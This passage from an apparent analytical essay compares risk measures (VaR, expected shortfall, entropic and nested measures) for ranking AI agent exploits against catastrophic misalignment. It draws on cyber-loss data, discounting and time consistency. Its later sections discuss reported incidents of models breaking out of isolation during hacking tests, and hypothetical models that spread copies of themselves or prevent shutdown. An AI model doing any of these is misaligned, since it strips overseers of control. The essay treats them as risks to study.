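The power *a* is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. With an index of 2, losses ten times as large are 100 times rarer. With an index of 1 they are ten times rarer, and with an index of 0.8 only about six times rarer.

Losses above any threshold follow the same law, with the threshold as the new minimum. When *a* is above 1, the average Pareto loss is the minimum times *a*/(*a* − 1). At every level *p*, therefore,

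ES*ₚ*(*L*) = VaR*ₚ*(*L*) × *a*/(*a* − 1).

| Tail index | ES divided by VaR |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 101 |
| 1 or below | Infinite |

The old bank rule, which uses VaR at 99%, and the new one, which uses ES at 97.5%, give nearly the same result for a bell curve but very different results for a fat tail. For a Pareto loss with an index of 1.1, ES at 97.5% is 4.8 times VaR at 99%.

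Dividing the loss into layers, from *m* to 10*m*, from 10*m* to 100*m*, and so on, shows why the score becomes infinite. Each layer is ten times as thick as the one before. With an index of 1, the chance of reaching it is a tenth as high, so every layer adds the same amount to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many layers. With a lower index, each layer adds more than the last. ES also averages over infinitely many layers, so it is infinite at every confidence level. VaR stays finite because it is a single quantile of the loss.

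### Which measures stay finite

The same reasoning applies to the other measures. Under the distortion *s*^β, the score of a Pareto loss with index *a* equals the expected loss of a Pareto with index *a* × β, so it is finite only if *a* × β exceeds 1.

| Measure | Tail index needed for a finite score |
|---|---|
| VaR | Any |
| Ignore the worst 1% | Any |
| Disutility with a ceiling | Any |
| Expected loss, ES, Wang transform | Above 1 |
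| Disutility with power γ | Above γ |
| Distortion *s*^β | Above 1/β |
| Square-root distortion | Above 2 |
| Entropic measure, largest possible loss | None is enough |

The more weight a measure puts on extreme losses, the thinner the tail must be for the measure to be finite. For a Pareto loss with a tail index of 1.5, the expected loss is three times the minimum loss, but the square-root score is infinite. The entropic measure is infinite for every Pareto loss because *e*^(*θL*) grows faster than any power of the loss. Only measures that don't depend on how large losses get beyond some point are always finite, and that insensitivity was the main complaint against them.

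Switching to another coherent measure does not rule out infinite scores. Freddy Delbaen proved in 2002 that no coherent measure gives a finite score to every random loss, provided that outcomes can have arbitrarily small probabilities. By Kusuoka's theorem, coherent measures that depend only on the loss distribution are built from ES at different levels. ES is never below the expected loss, so an infinite expected loss makes the score infinite. Chen and Wang (2024) note in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that convex measures have the same problem.

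Two threats with infinite scores tie, so the scores can't rank them. Chen and Wang suggest comparing the losses quantile by quantile and adding up the differences. This ranks two Pareto losses with the same index, since the one with the larger minimum is worse at every quantile. But if the indices differ and both are below 1, the loss with the lower index always ranks as worse, whatever the minimums. A threat with an index of 0.79 and a minimum of one cent would rank above a threat with an index of 0.80 and a minimum of $1 trillion, even though nobody can estimate a tail index precisely enough to tell 0.79 from 0.80.

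### The reply that real losses are bounded

Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, though they accept that no real loss is infinite, because there is only so much money in the world. They also argue that cutting the models off at a maximum loss can give varying or misleading results.

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8 and cannot exceed *C* times the minimum, the average loss is 5*C*^0.2 − 4 times the minimum. With a minimum of $10,000 and a cap of $10 billion, the average is about $750,000. Raising the cap to $100 billion raises the average to about $1.2 million. All of the increase comes from the one incident in 63,000 with a loss above $10 billion. With an index of 2, the same change of cap would have almost no effect on the average.

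The cap can also determine how threats rank. Suppose Threat B still has a probability of 0.005, but its loss if it occurs follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8 and a minimum of 1,000. The last row of the table uses Posner's price for human extinction, $336 quadrillion, as the cap.

| Cap on B's loss ($ billion) | Expected loss | VaR at 99.9% | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 7,477 | 422 |
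| 100,000 | 43 | 7,477 | 1,821 |
| 1,000,000 | 80 | 7,477 | 7,389 |
| 336,000,000 | 299 | 7,477 | 244,000 |
| *Threat A, for comparison* | *73* | *1,000* | *177* |

Under expected loss, Threat B overtakes Threat A when the cap passes about $710 trillion. The other two measures rank Threat B first at every cap shown. But the square-root score grows almost 600-fold from the first row to the fourth, which could easily reverse a comparison with a third threat.

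The reply therefore removes the infinity, but the analyst must still choose a number that matters just as much. For agent exploits, that number depends partly on facts, such as how much money attackers could reach. For catastrophic misalignment, it is mostly a judgement about how bad the worst outcome would be. A defender of expected loss can reasonably say that a ranking should depend on that judgement, but then the size of the loss assigned to extinction needs as much argument as its probability.

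### How fat the tails of cyber losses are

Nobody has enough data to estimate a tail index for agent exploits, so the closest evidence comes from cyber incidents in general. Those estimates are for single incidents, but a yearly total has the same tail index as the incidents in it, unless the number of incidents has a fatter tail.

The shares of losses above successive thresholds give a rough tail index. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) describes a database in which 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. Losses above $100 million are 3.6 times rarer than those above $10 million, which corresponds to an index of about 0.55. Losses above $1 billion are 8.2 times rarer again, which corresponds to an index of about 0.92. Both are below 1, though the tail seems to get thinner as losses grow. The mean loss is around 160 times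 the median.

More careful estimates mostly agree that the tail index for cyber losses is below 1. Chen and Wang cite studies that put it between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,792 incidents with known costs from 2008 to 2020 and found typical values below 0.5. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used three databases and found an index below 1 in most cases, with fatter tails for the number of stolen records than for financial losses.

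The main exception is a study of complaints to the French Gendarmerie, the police force for rural and outer suburban areas. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) concluded that the expected loss is finite. The complainants are individuals and mostly small firms, who have less to lose than the companies whose losses make the news.

Catastrophic incidents that hit many organisations at once come closest to the upper end of Threat A. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The number of victims, weighted for the number of claims in each year, fits a power law with an index of 0.74. The paper assumes that the largest event cost $2 billion and that costs are proportional to the number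 of victims. The last column below divides the loss by the average waiting time.

| Event of at least ($ billion) | Average wait (years) | Cost per year of waiting ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 206 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 906 | 2.2 |

Henderson and colleagues find this reassuring, because natural disasters have cost more than $200 billion twice in the past 20 years and the insurance market coped. The last column is less reassuring because the rarer events cost more per year than the common ones, so an average over the whole table depends on where the table stops. The waiting times are also very uncertain. For a $200 billion event, the standard deviation across resampled data is 621 years, three times the estimated wait. Two distributions with thinner tails fit the data slightly better than the power law, but the difference is not statistically significant.

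Past losses also give reason to doubt that the tail stays this fat. If cybercrime losses had a tail index of 0.8 all the way up, a year's total would on average be about five times the largest single loss. But NotPetya, a malware attack in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, a fiftieth of the central estimate for one year's cybercrime losses. Either the tail gets thinner before it reaches the largest events, or larger losses have been avoided by chance.

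AI agents could make the tail fatter. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a report whose lead author works for an AI insurance company. It estimates that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, but Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting worse. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false claims in AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were bringing wrongful death suits against AI companies.

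These cases do not show that the tail index has fallen, because Trout and colleagues also estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year, and more incidents produce a larger maximum even if the distribution stays the same. With an index of 0.8, quadrupling the number of incidents would typically make the largest one 5.7 times as large. Their better evidence is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of businesses at once.

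### Estimating a tail from a few losses

The Hill estimator, the standard method for estimating a tail index, uses only the largest losses, those above a chosen threshold. It averages the logarithms of their ratios to the threshold and takes the reciprocal of that average. A low threshold brings in ordinary losses that may not follow the power law, and a high one leaves very few observations. With 100 losses above the threshold and a true index of 1, the estimate will usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2. ES is infinite if the index is 1 or less, but only six times VaR if it is 1.2.

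The choice of threshold can change the estimated tail index as much as sampling error does. For the number of accounts affected by malicious attacks, Eling and colleagues got an index of 0.84 with one rule for choosing the threshold and 1.29 with another. ES is infinite at the first value and about 4.4 times VaR at the second.

Some software returns a finite ES even when the true ES is infinite. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, train AI systems to reduce ES by fitting a tail to the largest simulated losses. Their method matches the average and variance of those losses, so it never returns a tail index of 2 or below. That may suit the financial hedging they study, but an analyst who applied it to cyber losses would get a finite ES whatever the data.

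Methods that guarantee an upper limit on ES have to assume a cap on losses. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) derives a limit that mixes the observed tail with this cap. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, the limit on ES at 95% includes about a quarter of the cap, even if no observed loss came near it.

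Extrapolation also fails if the worst events differ in kind from those in the data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested a method that scores how close an AI model comes to failure on a sample of prompts and extends the pattern to rarer prompts. On real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models. A sample can easily miss a rare type of prompt that causes the worst failures. Similarly, a tail fitted to thefts and data breaches describes larger thefts and breaches, but gives little information about an AI system that escapes human control.

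VaR's robustness becomes more attractive when a few losses carry so much weight. Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo showed in 2010 that robustness conflicts with subadditivity when analysts estimate a risk measure from past losses. With 1,000 recorded losses, ES at 99% averages the ten largest. If a clerk mistakenly adds two zeros to the largest, ES rises by 9.9 times the loss's correct value, while VaR at 99% does not change.

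Range value at risk is a compromise between value at risk and expected shortfall. It averages the quantiles between two levels and ignores everything above the upper one. It is robust and finite for every tail, but it is not coherent. With levels of 95% and 99%, Threat A scores 200 and Threat B scores 0. Raising the upper level to 99.9% changes the scores to 347 and 816, so the ranking depends on which upper level the analyst chooses. Robustness is useful if an extreme entry is probably a mistake, but if the entry is a genuine warning, a robust measure discards the most informative loss in the record.

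### When pooling makes losses worse

When the expected loss is infinite, a government facing many independent threats can't rely on the average, which was one argument for using expected loss. The average of observed losses does not converge as more are added. With a tail index of 0.8, it is typically about 1.8 times as high after ten times as many losses.

Sharing losses can then make very large losses more likely for each insurer. Suppose ten insurers each face one independent loss with a tail index of 0.8 and agree that each will pay a tenth of every loss. A single loss must now be ten times as large to cost an insurer a given very large amount, which makes it 6.3 times rarer. But any of the ten losses could now cost the insurer that much, so its chance of losing more than that amount rises by a factor of 10/6.3, or about 1.6. With an index of 2, the chance would fall to a tenth of its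 original level.

*Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces early results of this kind to the economist Eugene Fama in 1965. Chen's *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) gives a stronger version for Pareto losses with infinite means. A share in the pool is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level, so everyone who prefers smaller losses should refuse to pool, however they feel about risk. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) explains this intuitively. Pooling brings losses closer to the average, which normally helps, but here the average is infinite, so people are better off far from it.

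If losses are capped, pooling can no longer raise ES, though it can still raise VaR at confidence levels where the cap has little effect. Insurers limit what they pay on each policy, so the extreme result applies mainly to whoever bears the losses above those limits.

The same arithmetic applies to the dependence on three model providers. Suppose ten businesses would each suffer a Pareto loss, and one shared defect causes all ten losses at once, in equal size. When the index is 2, an extreme total is ten times as likely as it would be with independent losses. Oddly, when the index is 0.8, it is less likely. But a business can't lose more than it owns and owes, so each loss has an upper limit. Very large totals then require many businesses to fail together, and for totals that large, Trout and colleagues are right to worry about shared models.

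### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists have already had a version of this argument. In 2009 Martin Weitzman argued that a fat tail can overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the future. In his model, the extra unit is worth *C*^(−η), where *C* is future consumption and η measures aversion to risk, so its value grows without limit as future consumption approaches zero. He assumed that consumption growth follows a bell curve whose width people have to estimate from limited data. Averaging over the possible widths turns the thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed Student *t* distribution.

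With a fat tail, the probability of a collapse falls more slowly as the collapse nears total than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises. The average value of that extra unit is therefore infinite, and people should give up almost anything for it. More data makes the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make the average finite. Weitzman thought climate change might fit this pattern because nobody knows how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He roughly estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C.

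Weitzman did not think society should spend everything it has on the climate. He limited the value he placed on civilisation's survival and showed that the amount society should be willing to spend grows without bound as that limit rises. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy may depend mainly on how the analyst treats the worst cases.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires the value of extra consumption to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay nearly everything to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin, but real societies spend only modest sums on risks such as asteroid impacts. Nordhaus also argued that people could learn that warming was worse than expected and change course before consumption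 collapsed.

Weitzman's point that a threat can have a fat tail simply because nobody knows its scale also applies to AI, since nobody has data on the scale of a misalignment catastrophe. But this doesn't put catastrophic misalignment first, because the scale of future agent exploits is also unknown, and if both threats have infinite expected losses, the theorem gives no way to rank them. The theorem also doesn't apply if only the probability is uncertain. Threat B's loss is either 10,000 or nothing, so its expected loss cannot exceed 10,000, whatever probability the experts assign.

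Nordhaus's objection to unlimited values also applies, and it leads back to a ceiling on disutility and the problems Beckstead and Thomas found with one. His point about learning fits agent exploits better than catastrophic misalignment. Henderson and colleagues recount that during the NotPetya attack, companies the malware had not yet reached shut down their computers to keep it out, but the misalignment people fear most involves a system that could prevent anyone from shutting it down.

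## How the time horizon changes the ranking

Every score so far covers one year of losses, but organisations often commit money for much longer. To extend the invented example to ten years, suppose Threat A's losses are independent from year to year, with the same probabilities each year. Threat B can happen only once, with a 0.5% chance in each year until it does. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%.

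| Horizon | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B | ES at 95% of A | ES at 95% of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 73 | 50 | 360 | 1,000 |
| 10 years | 730 | 489 | 1,750 | 9,780 |
| 30 years | 2,190 | 1,396 | 3,730 | 10,000 |

The comparison by expected loss hardly changes. Threat A's score is 1.46 times Threat B's over one year and 1.49 times over ten. The ratio rises only because Threat A keeps causing losses after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe ended Threat A's losses from the following year onward, the ratio would stay at 1.46.

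Under expected shortfall (ES), Threat B's score rises from 2.8 times Threat A's over one year to 5.6 times over a decade. For Threat A, a decade has a 9.6% chance of including at least one year with a loss of 1,000, but only a 0.4% chance of including two. Even among the worst 5% of decades, most have one terrible year and nine with much smaller losses, so Threat A's ES rises only about fivefold. For Threat B, each extra year adds almost half a percentage point to the chance of losing 10,000. All of that probability falls in the worst 5% of cases, so Threat B's ES rises about tenfold.

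This growth stops in the eleventh year, when the catastrophe fills the whole tail. From then on Threat B's ES stays at 10,000 while Threat A's keeps rising, and Threat A overtakes it after roughly a century. At the 99% level the tail fills in the third year, and Threat B's lead shrinks slightly over the decade, from 5 times Threat A's ES to about 4.7 times. Ten years at 95% is therefore close to the combination that gives Threat B its largest lead. However, the table counts the catastrophe's loss only once. If people never recovered from it, losses would continue every year, and the 10,000 figure would have to grow with the horizon.

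The averaging also depends on losses being independent from year to year. Losses from agent exploits may not be, because attackers can reuse a method until someone blocks it, and a few companies supply most of the models they attack. If Threat A's losses came in identical pairs of years, its ten-year ES would be about 2,530, and Threat B's would be 3.9 times as large. If one random draw set Threat A's losses for all ten years, its ES would be 3,600, and Threat B's would be 2.7 times as large, about the same ratio as over one year. Threat A's expected loss is 730 in every case.

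The horizon can reverse the ranking if the danger from misalignment (Threat B) is growing. Suppose Threat B's probability is 0.05% in the first year and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, reaching 0.95% in the tenth. The chance of a catastrophe within the decade is still about 4.9%, so the ten-year scores barely change. But Threat B's one-year ES is only 100 in the first year and 300 in the second, both below Threat A's 360. An organisation that looked one year ahead would rank agent exploits (Threat A) first in both years, which could be a serious mistake if defences against misalignment take a decade to build.

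### Discounting later losses

Economists usually discount later losses, dividing a loss *t* years away by (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*, where *r* is the annual discount rate. Suppose the AI systems deployed this year carry Threat B's 0.5% chance of catastrophe, but the loss would occur 15 years from now. At 3% a year, Threat B's expected loss drops from 50 to 32 and its ES from 1,000 to about 642. Threat B still ranks first under ES, but Threat A regains first place at a discount rate slightly above 7%.

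The usual formula for the rate, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, is

*r* = δ + η*g*,

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being itself counts for less because it comes later. With δ at 1%, η at 1 and *g* at 2%, the discount rate is 3%.

The growth term makes sense for agent exploits, since losing a given sum will hurt people less in 15 years if they are richer. But a catastrophe could leave them poorer. Each dollar would then matter more, and the term should raise the score. Greaves's survey of this debate, *Discounting for climate change*, cautions that the standard framework is built for small changes. The framework also takes the number of people alive at each date as given, although extinction would reduce that number to zero.

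Most of the philosophical dispute concerns δ. If δ is 1%, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years. Longtermists reject this because they think a life in the distant future matters morally as much as a present one. Defenders of a positive δ can reply that nearly everyone cares more about people close to them, and that a rate of zero might require the present generation to sacrifice almost everything for the much larger number of people who could live later.

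Greaves distinguishes between how good an outcome is and what people ought to do. Many moral theories allow parents to spend money on their own child that would do more good for strangers, without implying that the strangers' suffering is less bad. Similarly, a government might be entitled to favour its present citizens, but that would justify limiting what it spends on the future, not scoring a later catastrophe as smaller. This makes a δ of zero the more natural choice for ranking threats by how bad they are. Over 15 years the choice matters little, since most of the people at risk are already alive and a δ of 1% alone would lower Threat B's ES only to 861.

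Even someone who counts every life equally has a reason to discount, because future people may never exist. The essay *the discount rate is not zero* calls this discounting for the likelihood of existing. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, Threat B's ES falls only from 1,000 to 985 over 15 years.

The exact annual extinction rate becomes important over longer periods. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1% is at least ten times too high. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005% at Stern's rate and 37% at a tenth of it. A person who finds both rates equally credible should average those chances, which gives about 18%. A constant annual rate of 0.017% would give the same chance, so the effective rate is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

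The same essay points out that only extinction justifies this kind of discounting. After a nuclear war that killed most people, later losses could still harm the survivors or their descendants. The discount rate should also exclude Threat B, because otherwise a higher risk of misalignment would reduce the weight given to it.

Other dangers can change the value of preventing a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* gives the example that investing in AI alignment is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming soon, and much more if alignment would make such a war less likely. It also examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will fall. If that is right, surviving the next few decades would secure a very long future. If the risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe mostly leaves people exposed to the next. Rethink Priorities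 finds that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only under a few sets of assumptions.

Distant forecasts are also less reliable, and Rethink Priorities argues that a Bayesian may therefore give them less weight. Suppose a study estimates that a safeguard would prevent an average loss of 25, while past experience suggests that such safeguards achieve nothing on average. If the two are equally precise, a Bayesian would estimate 12.5. If the study's estimate has nine times the variance of the one from past experience, the answer would be 2.5. This is a good reason to distrust precise claims about what a programme will achieve decades from now, but not a reason to count later harm as less important. The same calculation would raise the estimate if past experience suggested a larger effect than the study did.

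### Rankings that are certain to reverse

A ranking method is time consistent if a ranking that is certain to hold tomorrow already holds today. Without this property, an organisation could adopt a plan that it knows it will want to change, whatever it learns in the meantime.

Expected shortfall (ES) does not have this property. Take ES at 50%, the average of the worst half of cases, and suppose we will learn tomorrow which of two equally likely states the world is in.

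| | Loss X | Loss Y | ES of X | ES of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow, in the first state | 4 or 0, with even odds | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Tomorrow, in the second state | 10 or 0, with even odds | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Today | 10, 4, 0 or 0, equally likely | 9 or 3, with even odds | 7 | 9 |

X will rank as worse than Y tomorrow whichever state occurs, yet Y ranks as worse today, because "the worst half" is drawn from different sets of results on the two days. Tomorrow it will be drawn only from the state that has occurred, so X's worst half will be its worse result in that state. Today it is drawn from both states together, so Y's worst half is the whole of the second state, while X's is one bad result from each state.

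Ranking by the worst of several probability models can produce the same kind of reversal. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, give an example in which a coin with an unknown probability of heads, either 0.4 or 0.6, is tossed twice, and a loss of 100 occurs if the results differ. Before the first toss, both models put the chance of different results at 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, so the worst-case expected loss is 48. After the first toss, whatever its result, one of the models gives a 60% chance that the second will differ, so the worst-case expected loss rises to 60. A guaranteed loss of 50 therefore ranks as worse than the coin bet before the first toss but is certain to rank as better after it.

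This happens because the worst model after heads is not the worst model after tails. *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2007) shows that a worst-case rule is time consistent when the set of models is "stable", meaning that it includes every combination that follows one model up to some point and another afterwards. Adding those combinations to the coin example raises today's score from 48 to 60. An analyst who ranks AI threats by the most pessimistic of several experts' forecasts would similarly have to include forecasts that no single expert holds, such as one expert's forecast for the next five years followed by another's for the years after that.

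Roorda and Schumacher think full time consistency may be too strict a requirement for a measure that sets reserves. Their paper *Membership Conditions for Consistent Families of Risk Measures* (2012) studies a weaker requirement, that today's score should lie between the lowest and highest scores possible tomorrow. The losses X and Y both meet it, but ES can violate it in other cases. Suppose there are two equally likely states, the first with a 1-in-4 chance of losing 10 and the second with a certain loss of 6. Tomorrow's ES at 50% will be 5 in the first state or 6 in the second, but today's is 7.

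### Nested measures

The standard fix is to work backwards. An analyst first scores the final year for each situation that might exist when it begins. The analyst then treats those scores as losses when scoring the year before, and so on back to the present. Iancu and colleagues cite a theorem that every time-consistent measure has this nested form. In the table above, nesting ES at 50% gives X a score of 10, the worse of 4 and 10, and gives Y a score of 9. X now ranks as worse on both days.

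If an analyst nests ES at 95% year by year, Threat B still ranks first over ten years, but its score is only 1.8 times Threat A's instead of 5.6 times. Threat A no longer benefits from averaging good years with bad ones, so each year adds 360, for a total of 3,600. For Threat B, each yearly step multiplies the weight of the 0.5% chance by 20, to 10%, so the ten-year score is 10,000 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6,510.

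Iancu and colleagues show that repeating a measure can either raise or lower the score. Here, nesting doubles Threat A's score and cuts Threat B's by a third. The common objection that nested scores are too cautious, which managers raised with Iancu and colleagues and which Roorda and Schumacher make about taking a "VaR of VaR's", therefore applies only to Threat A. Iancu and colleagues give more weight to the difficulty of interpreting the final number. An ES of 9,780 is the average loss in the worst 5% of decades, while the nested score of 6,510 is not an average over any particular share of decades.

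*Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) shows that even a plan that is optimal today under nested ES can be one that people would want to abandon later. This can happen because losses in a mild state may not affect today's score. In the example of X and Y, cutting the loss of 4 in the first state to 1 would leave X's nested score at 10. A planner who looks only at the score has no reason to prepare the cut, but will wish they had if the first state occurs.

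### The entropic measure

Entropic measures are time consistent without special nesting because they depend on the average of *e*^(*θL*), and averaging tomorrow's averages gives the same answer as averaging everything today.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that entropic measures are the only ones that satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance, are time consistent, depend only on the loss distribution and give a positive score to any possible loss, however unlikely. Entropic measures here include those with negative *θ*, which describe people who like risk, and the two limits, expected loss and the largest possible loss. Only the two limits are coherent, so a person who also wants coherence has to choose between them.

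The next table compares the ways of extending a score over time. In the second row, the analyst adds up the losses for the whole period and applies ES once.

| Measure | A, 10 years | B, 10 years | A, 30 years | B, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 730 | 489 | 2,190 | 1,396 |
| ES at 95% of the total | 1,750 | 9,780 | 3,730 | 10,000 |
| ES at 95%, nested yearly | 3,600 | 6,510 | 10,800 | 9,580 |
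| Entropic, *θ* = 0.0001 | 735 | 807 | 2,206 | 2,150 |

The nested and entropic measures rank Threat B first over ten years and Threat A first over thirty. Both add the risk from each of Threat A's independent years in full, while Threat B's score levels off because the catastrophe can happen only once. Anyone who finds time consistency compelling therefore has less reason to expect a longer horizon to move the catastrophe up the ranking.

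The entropic measure has other drawbacks. It is not positively homogeneous, as *On E-Backtesting* (2026) notes, and its score can grow far faster than the loss. If Threat B's loss were 100,000 instead of 10,000, its one-year score would rise from 86 to about 47,000. Fat tails also make the score infinite. To estimate the measure, *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) therefore has to assume that losses are well behaved, which is probably false for cyber losses.

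The entropic measure's sensitivity to the size of losses also makes its ranking more sensitive to discounting. If Threat B's loss falls 15 years out, a discount rate δ of about 0.65% is enough to put Threat A first under the entropic measure with *θ* at 0.0001, compared with 7% under ES. A small disagreement about δ can therefore change the entropic ranking without changing the ES ranking.

Kupper and Schachermayer prove that if translation invariance is not required and some continuity conditions hold, a time-consistent ranking based on the loss distribution must average some increasing function of the loss. Dropping translation invariance therefore readmits expected disutility in general, including squared disutility, but still excludes ES and all distortion measures except expected loss.

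In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) first show that the entropic result holds even with two periods, so a short horizon does not avoid it. They then question the condition that a score may depend only on the distribution of the final loss. Two threats can have the same distribution even though people will learn the outcome of one next year and of the other only at the end of the horizon. If the score may also depend on when the uncertainty is resolved, many more measures become time consistent, including nested ES.

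However, nested ES also depends on when people learn the outcome. If they find out year by year whether the catastrophe happens, Threat B scores 6,510. If they learned next year whether it would happen at any point in the decade, the whole 4.9% chance would fall within a single step, and the score would be about 9,780. Early warning therefore makes Threat B look about 50% worse, even though the chance of catastrophe is the same and the warning would normally be welcome because it gives people time to prepare. For ranking threats, this seems at least as troubling as a predictable reversal.

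The case for time consistency is strongest when an organisation makes commitments that are hard to undo, such as a ten-year research programme. An organisation that can easily revise its ranking every year loses less from an occasional predictable reversal, and might reasonably prefer ordinary ES because it is easier to explain.

### Whether the two threats are separate

Adding up each threat's losses over ten years assumes that what happens with one threat reveals nothing about the other and has no effect on it. This is harder to believe for a decade than for a single year, because today's agents could develop into the systems people fear in that time.

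Experts already have trouble separating the threats. Dangerous capabilities, the top-ranked risk in the 2026 report by Saeri and colleagues, covers harm from malicious users, misaligned systems and accidents. Its definition includes both hacking ability and self-proliferation, the ability of an AI system to spread copies of itself. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this category overlaps in practice with weapons and cyberattacks. The framework they used assigns each risk to its most relevant category but doesn't treat the categories as mutually exclusive. A model that breaks into other computers to keep running would be an agent exploit now and possibly the start of a catastrophe later.

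The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, disclosed in July 2026, count as losses under Threat A, but they may also be evidence about Threat B. Of the two invented experts, the first puts the catastrophe's yearly probability at 0.05% and the second at 5%. Suppose an analyst gives the second a 10% chance of being right. Threat B's probability is then about 0.55% and its expected loss about 55, below Threat A's 73. Suppose also that such an incident is three times as likely if the second expert is right as if the first is. After seeing one, the analyst should raise the second expert's chance to 25%, which raises Threat B's expected loss to about 129 and ranks it first. Even an incident that did no damage would reverse the ranking if it were about one and a half times as likely under the second expert's estimate as under the first's.

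How much the real incidents should change anyone's mind depends on their cause. Anthropic attributes its own cases mainly to operational failures, which implies a small update, because a wrongly configured network can let a model out whether or not misalignment is a serious danger. OpenAI attributes its case to misalignment, which implies a larger update. But both companies' models were taking hacking tests that required them to break into systems. None of this shows a model pursuing a long-term plan or resisting shutdown, which the feared catastrophe would probably involve. A modest update seems right, because the incidents are better evidence that isolation can fail than that a model would use its freedom to seize control.

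Exploits could also help cause a catastrophe, for example if attackers stole a powerful model and removed its safeguards. Suppose exploits accounted for a fifth of Threat B's probability. Stopping all agent exploits would then prevent an expected loss of 83 a year, the original 73 plus 10 from averted catastrophes, and other routes to catastrophe would account for the remaining 40. An analyst who adds the scores must count the 10 only once.

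A decade with many agent exploits might also end with a lower risk of catastrophe than a quiet one, because frequent, survivable incidents give companies a chance to find weaknesses in their controls before a more capable system can exploit them. That would require companies to notice the incidents, which the victims Anthropic contacted had failed to do.

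## What the ranking is for

The Dutch government weighs deaths differently in different decisions. Its limits for hazardous industrial sites and its nuclear rules give extra weight to large accidents, but its cost-benefit analyses of flood defences count every death equally. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis, argues that pressing for uniform criteria "is to confuse equity and efficiency". Limits protect people from too much danger caused by someone else's business, while cost-benefit analysis is used to get the most protection from a budget.

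If the same is true of AI, agent exploits (Threat A) could rightly rank first for one decision and catastrophic misalignment (Threat B) for another. Some analysts would prefer one measure for everything. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that society eventually express the risk it will accept from AI as probability times severity, which amounts to expected loss. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) recommends minimising expected disutility instead of setting a separate limit for each size of accident.

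### The legal definition of a catastrophe

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

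- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

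The definition specifies a severity but not a probability. Threat B would qualify if a 1 in 200 chance counts as material. Threat A might not, even though it costs at least $50 billion a year. The law counts single incidents rather than annual totals, as Anterola and colleagues also point out, and a yearly loss of $50 billion could consist of 50,000 attacks that cost $1 million each. An attack that people closely supervised might also fall outside the definition, however much it cost. But a single multibillion-dollar attack by an unsupervised agent would qualify, so the definition does not simply separate the two threats.

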